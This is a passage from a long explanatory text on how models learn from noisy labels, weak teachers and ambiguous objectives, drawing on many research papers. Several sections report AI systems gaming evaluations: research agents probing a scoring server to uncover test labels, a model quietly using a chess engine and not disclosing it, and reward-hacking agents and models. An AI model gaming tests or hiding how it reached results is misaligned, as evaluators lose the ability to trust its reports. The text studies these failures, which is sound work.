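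It can do so because the model uses the same weights for every question. A method that solves one algebra problem helps with the next, so correct verdicts on some questions improve the answers to others. Yang and colleagues saw this when they trained a model with 4 billion weights on 800 problems, half of which had wrong answer keys. Measured against the true answers, the model's accuracy at first rose about equally on both halves. Later, accuracy on the half with wrong keys fell behind.

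As in the warbler example, errors cancel if the model treats the mislabelled cases like the correctly labelled ones around them, and they are learned if it can tell them apart. A model that learns general methods combines evidence from many questions, and most of that evidence is right. With enough repetition, a large model can also memorize individual questions, and it can then learn a wrong answer to one of them, just as it can learn the wrong label for a small group of juvenile warblers. Lv and colleagues used 57,000 problems and reported 150 steps of 128 problems each, so their model probably never saw a question twice. Zhu and Kang went through their mathematics problems three times and their 600 database examples ten times.

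The kind of error rewarded probably matters as well as repetition. A reversed verdict rewards every wrong answer, and wrong answers to different questions have little in common. An answer key made from the model's own mistakes rewards specific errors, some of which recur from question to question. The faults in BIRD may recur too, for example if annotators misread the same database column in the same way.

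Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, ran something close to a direct test by replacing a share of the answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to those from clean data with up to 30% of the keys wrong, although on a simple reading of J this should have been very damaging. On mathematics, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong. Llama models, which had seen less mathematics in pre-training, learned to match the wrong keys about as readily as the right ones, and they did worse on new mathematics problems once half the keys were wrong.

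The mathematics results disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang write that they found no safe level of noise, but a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is also close to the result with clean data. A few incorrect answer keys do little harm to a capable model in mathematics. The database result is stronger evidence that wrong labels do harm, because the losses were larger and people had made the errors during ordinary work.

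Two findings fit the theory badly. When all of Zhu and Kang's keys were wrong, J was negative or zero on every question, yet the model still finished above its starting score on first attempts. It had probably learned to format its answers properly, since even a wrong key rewards only answers that the grader can read. When the keys were random whole numbers, J should have been close to zero and the model should only have drifted, but its accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below its starting level. Dividing by σ may partly explain the drop. If one attempt in sixteen matches a random key by luck, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group.

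Wasted questions can also lower a model's performance. Yang and colleagues tried keys that the model would almost never produce. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% when 10% of the keys were of this kind and 36.1% when half were. They raised the 36.1% to 44.9% by replacing a key with the model's own most common answer whenever that answer stayed the same and its share kept rising.

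### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The errors so far have depended on the question. A grader can also err on a certain style of answer, and the model controls its style. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into the grader for long sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with an accurate grader raised both models from about 20% correct to about 90%.

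Rejecting good answers did surprisingly little lasting harm. One grader rejected everything written in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned addition. A model can move away from a style that the grader wrongly rejects if it sometimes produces another one. If the grader rejects every answer in a subject, the model learns nothing in that subject because no alternative is accepted.

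Accepting bad answers was worse. When a grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the OLMo model levelled off at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% under the accurate grader. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had begun to write Python code that it could not run, followed by a made-up result. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how good the answers containing each word already were. Answers that open with "Certainly" tend to contain sound arithmetic, so rewarding the word does not discourage the arithmetic. Rewarding "python" encourages a way of answering that gets the sum wrong.

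J does not predict these outcomes, because it changes as the model learns. At the start, few answers contain the word, so the false-positive rate is low and J is close to 1. By the end, almost every answer contains it, so the grader accepts everything and J is close to 0. A low initial error rate therefore does not prevent a bad outcome. Egashira and colleagues also compared a grader that accepted near misses both above and below the right number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer errors at the start, but the models it trained ended up worse, apparently because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

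These results all come from one artificial task with errors that the researchers planted. Egashira and colleagues could also limit the damage by bringing back the accurate grader for some steps. Using it on one step in ten rescued most of the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

### Learning from coin tosses

*Spurious Rewards* also reported a result that bad answer keys do not explain. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, regardless of its answers. J is zero for such rewards, so the model should not have improved, but its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data was collected.

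One explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. It also suggests that the gains look bigger than they are, because the format of the test questions makes the untrained Qwen model score below its real ability.

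Shao and colleagues favour a different mechanism, in which clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This Qwen model often reasons in a style resembling computer code, which works well for it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also argues that contamination cannot explain its own results, because its training problems do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen's data. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

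In all of these explanations, the improvement comes from something already in the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) builds on that idea, using coin-toss rewards to measure how much ability training can bring out of a model without any information about correctness. In one experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens. Training went very differently depending on whether they came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, though the reward was equally uninformative in both cases.

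This weakens some of the evidence that training tolerates noise. Lv and colleagues rewarded their Qwen model only for using phrases such as "first, I need to", and it reached 70.21% on MATH-500 before declining, almost as high as the 72% it reached with 40% of the verdicts reversed. Since so much of the improvement needs no correct verdicts, the 72% is weak evidence of how well a model can learn something new from noisy ones. Llama-3.1-8B, which had less latent skill to bring out, collapsed when they reversed 30% of the verdicts. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the reported tolerance for wrong labels may be partly specific to Qwen.

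## How a model can become better than its teachers

The people who label data and write examples make mistakes, but a model that imitates them can often do better than they do. It can combine the judgments of many people, so that mistakes they do not share cancel out, and it can correct a teacher using what it learned elsewhere, though neither method works for every kind of mistake.

### The arithmetic of voting

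Suppose three judges each decide correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty textbook, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more such judges does not help.

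With more than two options, a vote can pick the right answer even if most voters are wrong. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move, and 20% choose each of three blunders. The best move wins the vote, although most players missed it.

Language models share many of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models by how much they agree beyond chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer. It found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. A vote among strong models may therefore remove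 fewer errors than the number of voters suggests.

### Chess models that beat the players they imitated

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for the effect of voting in a model that only imitates. They trained small language models, with 50 million weights each, on records of chess games from Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules or the board.

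Imitation alone does not produce a vote. In the position above, a model that has learned the players' habits gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it blunders as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot beat the best player in its data if all players contribute equally to every kind of position.

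The model can do better at a lower temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely options. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1 the best move keeps its 40%. At T = 0.5 it gets 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²), or 57%, and near zero it gets almost 100%. So at a very low temperature the model plays whichever move would win a vote among the players it learned from.

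Zhang and colleagues measured the models' strength by having each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Much of the gain came from a small share of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on an average move, but by more than 5 points on some. This pattern makes sense if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and do not all blunder in the same positions.

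The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data was not diverse enough. The mistakes that separate a 1000 player from a 1500 player may be random slips, but 1500 players also share misunderstandings that 2000 players don't have. In positions that came up often, the stronger players did choose less varied moves, but this measure leaves out most middlegame positions because they occur only once. Another possible explanation is that a small model that cannot see the board has trouble playing much above 1500 whatever its data, since none of the models got far beyond that rating.

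Voting can also combine specialists. Suppose ten experts each know one subject and guess among 20 possible answers in the others. On any question, the right answer gets 14.5% of their votes on average and each wrong answer gets 4.5%, so a low-temperature model trained on all ten would answer every subject correctly. But somebody has to know the answer. Zhang and colleagues stress that they showed only the removal of errors, and did not show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. (Programs that learn chess by playing against themselves can, because they do not depend on human moves.)

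### Strong students with weak teachers

Voting requires many teachers, but a student that already knows a lot can surpass a single one. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task and used it to label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a large pre-trained model on these labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to set a ceiling for the student's performance. Weak-to-strong generalization means that the large student outperforms its small teacher.

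They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A student can be scored by how much of the gap it closes between its teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach with correct labels, from 0 for none of the gap to 1 for all of it. In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of test photographs right. The student, a newer network that had learned from pictures without labels, got 64.2% right with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones. It therefore closed 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points, or 41.5% of the gap. A higher score doesn't always mean a better model. A weaker student closed 57.8% of its gap but got only 60.7% of the photographs right, because even with correct labels it reached only 63.7%.

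The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, the largest students often recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was almost as large as the student, but close to nothing when the teacher was one of the smallest. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Reward models do this same task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

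One method they tried was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the work with open models, describes this as training the student on a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student leans towards yes, which counts as 1. With equal weights, the new target is (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65, which is above 0.5, so the student can keep its answer. In the original experiments, this method raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student.

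The effect seems to depend on size. In EleutherAI's experiment, a student with 8 billion weights beat a teacher with half a billion on all 21 tasks that left room for improvement. The confidence method did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, which is too few to rule out chance.

### Disagreeing in the right places

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of the gap, so it has to disagree with some of the labels it trains on. Suppose the teacher gets 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 20. If the student corrects 17 mistakes and introduces 3 new ones, it gets 30 − 17 + 3 = 16 questions wrong. In general,

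student's errors = teacher's errors − (disagreements − 2 × new errors)

Theorists have found a similar relation for other ways of measuring error. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, write it as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the average disagreement between student and teacher, and ε is a remainder that reduces the benefit. Moses Charikar and colleagues proved the first version in 2024. They assumed that a blend of any two possible students is also a possible student, which is generally false for neural network classifiers. Xu and colleagues avoid this assumption by averaging over many training runs. They give a formula for ε, which is zero when the student's predictions match the average predictions of all the teachers that could have produced that student.

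This is similar to voting. A teacher's mistakes depend partly on chance, such as which examples it trained on, so another teacher would make different mistakes. A student does well if it learns what such teachers have in common. A student that answers at random also disagrees with its teacher often, but its ε is large, so the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement.

A student can outperform its teacher, even with only one teacher, if pre-training has made the correct rule easier to learn than the teacher's peculiar mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did. But when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it had begun to learn the mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery on language tasks by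 about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

Goel and colleagues separated what students already knew from what they learned from the teacher. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, and teachers averaged 79.2%. Students reached 82.5% after training on the teachers' labels, compared with 86.3% after training on correct labels. On test questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, students trained on the teacher's labels were right 71.9% of the time. They could not have learned those answers from the teacher. They were also right on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong, which suggests they learned from the teacher too. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation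 between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

These experiments may be easier than the real problem of humans training a superhuman model, for two reasons. The students had probably read questions much like the test questions during pre-training, whereas nobody has written down superhuman knowledge. A model trained on human writing may also imitate human mistakes more easily than it imitates a small model's mistakes.

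### AI agents as researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how AI agents found ways to recover almost the whole gap on one task in April 2026. The task was to choose the better of two chat answers, with a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model as the teacher and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model as the student. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five more days. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored its ideas. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap, and the whole effort cost about $18,000.

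Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explain several of the agents' methods. One, which recovered 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance that answer A is better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time in such cases, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

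so the new label favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.31 and the teacher's choice stands. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from clues such as its confidence and whether the student's opinion changes when the question is reworded. The student then trains on the revised labels.

The 0.97 figure probably overstates how good the best method is. The agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked, so they could adapt their methods to those questions. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up, which reveals the correct label. On a mathematics task, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer, which was usually right. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected.

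Results on tasks the agents had not worked on are better evidence. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 0.47 in judging code. Its result on code was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

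Anthropic also tried what it calls the agents' most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, and found no statistically significant improvement. Wen and colleagues report a change of 0.5 points and identify the method as the label-correcting one that recovered 0.78. They think it failed because the model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, though they tried only the simplest way of asking for those preferences. One trial isn't enough to tell whether the agents' other ideas would work at that scale. But the result fits the one for code, since a student needs some knowledge of its own to correct a teacher.

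### The errors that remain

A student may inherit one mistake and not another of the same size. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse this for simple students that learn only a linear rule on top of fixed features. In the basic case, the student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest:

student's error = its error with perfect labels + the inherited part of the teacher's error

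In their example, the teachers' average squared error is always 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in another. This could happen if, for instance, the teacher's error has parts of size 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. A student that inherits the small part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that inherits the large part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, more than its teacher's 5. So the most accurate teacher is not always the best one to learn from.

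A very capable student can represent more of its teacher's errors, but whether it learns them also depends on how much data it trains on and how easy the errors are to learn. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited data from one teacher would copy it exactly. Their students avoided many errors because they trained on limited data and the right answers were easier for them to learn. Limited data gives less protection against an error that follows a simple pattern, because such an error takes little data to learn.

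Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, examine one such pattern. Like the model that could fail to recognize insects against unusual backgrounds, a teacher may rely on pasture to recognize cows and on desert to recognize camels. In their theory, a student with enough of the teacher's labels always surpasses the teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' training data. If they are not, the student may fail to improve on the teacher however many labels it gets, and its gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. Results on standard image collections matched the theory. Giving the student more photographs with unusual backgrounds could therefore reduce its gain, perhaps because the teacher labels these worst.

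Developers can remove bad labels if they have a way to recognize them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher model's internal activity whether the teacher's answer to a question was right. The teacher answered only 52.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but about 98% of the answers that the network rated most likely to be correct were right. Training on those answers as labels improved a student with 14 billion weights from 79.4% to 87.1%, about as much as training on correct labels did. Training on unfiltered labels instead raised it to 86.0%, so the student may have needed to learn little more than what the task was. The network had to learn from correct labels for similar questions, and it became less reliable when the type of task changed.

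A student model can thus avoid a teacher's mistake if other teachers don't make it, or if the student has other evidence for the right answer. It tends to learn a mistake that all its teachers share and that nothing in its earlier training contradicts, especially if the mistake follows a simple pattern. The hospital software that used medical costs as a label for need made this kind of mistake, and a more capable model trained on the same costs would have made it too.

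More unlabelled examples may not reveal such a mistake either. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the correct answers differ, but each of two teachers gives exactly the same labels in both. In one situation, a student trained on the first teacher's labels becomes better than that teacher, and in the other it becomes worse. A developer can't tell the situations apart however much data the teachers provide, and so needs at least some answers from a more reliable source.

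## When data or instructions fit more than one task

Training data can fit more than one task even when it contains no errors. When insects and foliage appeared together in the training pictures, for example, a model could have learned to recognize either one. A vague instruction to a trained model creates the same problem. In both cases the system's own tendencies determine which task it does, so its performance depends on whether those tendencies match what people meant.

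### Equal scores, different models

An example from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) concerns epidemics. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease to β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

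β − 1/D

We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. A disease with β = 0.4 and D = 10 and one with β = 1.3 and D = 1 both grow at 0.3 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 40% of the population is infected with the first disease, compared with only about 3% for the second. A program that fits β and D to the early counts will return a pair that depends on its starting guess.

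Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a model's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting eye disease likewise differed more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

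When training data are ambiguous, some training runs find a good rule and others do not, and the usual test cannot distinguish between them. Data that favour a wrong rule cause a different problem, because every run will tend to learn that rule. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious moles with ink, so a skin-cancer classifier can improve its test score by detecting the ink.

In large language models, the seed seems to matter less. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pre-training runs, found that performance on standard tasks was largely stable across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models' next-word predictions during training. Predictions from models with different seeds diverged early on. They later became more similar again in larger models, but never did in smaller ones. However,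 agreement between runs is reassuring only if the models have learned the intended rule.

### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Every reward in training had been correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards.

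An agent can systematically favour one such goal over another. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Training had never rewarded colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found similar behaviour in other systems. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses. They also gave the language model Gopher ten example conversations in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then did a sum. Gopher replied "What's 6?"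 when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, even though the sum had no unknown variables.

More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But developers have to know what to vary, and a feature that never changes in training is easy to overlook. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples do not show how common the problem is.

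Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. They trained several models on these questions with reinforcement learning, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right, compared with 82% without the biased training. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly still solved the problems.

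Some models still worked out the correct answer and then selected a wrong option. A judge model found this in 66% of Qwen2.5 3B's responses, though a stricter check for the right number gave 19%. The shortcut may have been unusually easy to learn in this experiment, because the first stage of training had models answer with a letter and no working.

### What decides between behaviours that fit

A learner's tendency to favour some rules over others is called its inductive bias. Every learner needs one because any set of examples fits many rules. A preference for simple rules is often enough. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that, in a standard guarantee, the difficulty of learning depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. A million times as many rules adds only about 20 to that term, because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is about a million.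 However, the guarantee covers only new cases of the same kind as the training data, so it would not help when someone moves the coin.

For a model that has already been through pre-training, it also matters which behaviours it starts with. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealized model that picks behaviour i with probability wᵢ. Reinforcement learning adjusts a number ηᵢ for each behaviour, and a higher ηᵢ makes that behaviour more likely. If rᵢ is the average reward for behaviour i and r̄ is the average over all behaviours, then

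dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose a model solves multiple-choice problems by working them out 60% of the time, picks A without thinking 20% of the time, and fails the other 20%. If the correct answer is always A, the first two behaviours earn a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, so r̄ is 0.8. The number for solving rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the number for picking A at only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gap between them therefore widens in favour of solving, even though both behaviours earn full reward. If the model had started by picking A 60% of the time, the number for picking A would have risen faster instead. This may partly explain why the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut, though real training also changes the behaviours themselves.

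Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small model trained to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from the label. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The model could still work out the answers to B questions, but it now almost always responded as Alice. The setup was artificial, but the experiment shows that training on one set of tasks can remove good behaviour on another without removing the underlying ability.

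Pre-training also affects how broadly a model generalizes from later training. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, probably because those names appeared mostly in the work of 19th-century writers in its pre-training text. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about economics, and its answers on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste shifted in the same direction.

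People are not yet good at predicting such effects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied models that gave stereotypically evil answers on unrelated subjects after training on narrowly harmful examples. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict this result. The models could learn the narrow behaviour alone, but the general one was more stable and more efficient.

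### How models fill in vague instructions

The same tendencies make vague instructions usable. A person who asks for a week's itinerary in China does not have to add that each day's sights should be in the same city, because nearly everyone who asks wants that.

In 2022, models' ability to infer the intended task from ambiguous examples was still new. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and models labelled sentences that fitted two tasks. For example, if "The duck is in the canyon" is labelled X, X could mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor location. As the number of examples grew, the best models identified the intended task more accurately than people did. These models were both very large and trained on human feedback, and neither size nor feedback was enough by itself. The feedback probably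 taught the models which readings people tend to intend.

If 95% of the people who make a request mean the same thing by it, a model that always assumes that meaning will satisfy them without asking what they mean. But it will fail the other 5% every time, even if it learns more about what people usually mean.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated about half of the requirements for its job. Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for formatting requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only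 in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather.

A new version of a model may fail to meet unstated requirements that the previous version guessed correctly. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. After one GPT-4o update, the model was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who hadn't asked for skimmable text would have had little reason to test for it.

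Models can become less reliable at following each requirement when a prompt lists many. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o managed 85.0% when the prompt contained 19 of them. Some requirements conflicted, but many seemed to be overlooked because the list was long. Yang and colleagues got better results by searching for the subset worth stating and leaving out what the model would do anyway. The models they used date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle longer lists.

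### When the model can ask

A model can ask the user about an ambiguous task instead of guessing. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) found that models could often resolve the ambiguity by asking informative questions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much this helps coding agents. They adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by another model that had the full requirements. It then had to write the software without further help, and succeeded only if the result passed every acceptance test. For two of the models, they also tried allowing no questions and giving the full requirements at the start:

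| Model | No questions | After asking | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Missing information was a larger obstacle than limited ability. Full requirements raised Luna's success rate by 69 points, though it still failed 25% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% after asking its own questions. Luna is a weaker model, but it did at least as well when given the full requirements.

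The 6% figure probably overstates the harm that vague requests do in ordinary work. The tests depended on details such as how to start the program and how to format its output, which an agent could hardly guess and a real client might not care about. The simulated client also had an answer to every question, whereas real clients may be undecided or busy. The agents had instructions to clarify critical details, so the results do not show how often they would ask without being told.

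The agents sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. When Li and colleagues quizzed them about requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents got between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements wrong, depending on the model.

### A chess test with an ambiguous word

Hoang's *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (November 2026) repeats an experiment by Dean Valentine in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The instructions told Astra that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra could also access a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, and the instructions did not forbid using it. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. In its final message, it never disclosed that it had used the engine.

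Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own ability" and linked the phrase to a short definition that described doing a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five. Hoang next tried 41 wordings and retested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" alone reduced engine use to one game in ten.

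Five games is a small sample: even if Astra used the engine in 45% of games under the new definition, it would play five in a row without it about 5% of the time. But the wording clearly made a difference. If it hadn't, there would be a 1 in 53,130 chance that the five games without the engine, out of 25, were exactly the five with the new definition. The result still covers only one model and one kind of game.

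Hoang argues that the instruction allowed more than one reading, so it is unclear whether Astra cheated by using a chess engine in the first 20 games. OpenAI trains Astra to use tools, and someone who asks about its ability to prepare accounts would expect it to use a spreadsheet. The instructions also described the aim as beating the best chess algorithms, which Astra could hardly do without help. But Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability normally implies that the player chooses the moves. Astra's training data must also have included a great deal about players who were disqualified for consulting an engine. Astra's failure to mention the engine looks bad too, although nobody had asked how it won.

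The change in behaviour doesn't show whether Astra had misunderstood the instruction or had realized what the tester probably wanted and taken advantage of the loose wording. In either case, it would stop using the engine once it read the definition. Asking Astra before a game whether the tester would accept engine moves, or giving it someone to ask, would be more informative. The present evidence isn't enough to call the behaviour "cheating", but Astra's reading was not the natural one. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* had reported similar behaviour from earlier models such as o1-preview, which often hacked the test when told to win against a chess engine.

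Whatever Astra's reasons for using the engine, the test showed how well the engine plays chess, when the tester wanted to know how well Astra plays. Brendan Long objected in a reply to Hoang that an AI system that needs such precise wording is dangerous, because people have to know before they ask that it will do what they mean. Hoang could try 41 wordings because losing a game of chess does no harm and it was easy to check whether Astra had used the engine.

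## What happens when a system maximizes an imperfect score

The aim of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to maximize its points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, who raced in the normal way.

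OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability because its researchers assumed points would reflect how well a player raced. That was probably true of people, who hit many of the targets on their way to the finish, but it was not true of an algorithm that searched for whatever earned the most points.
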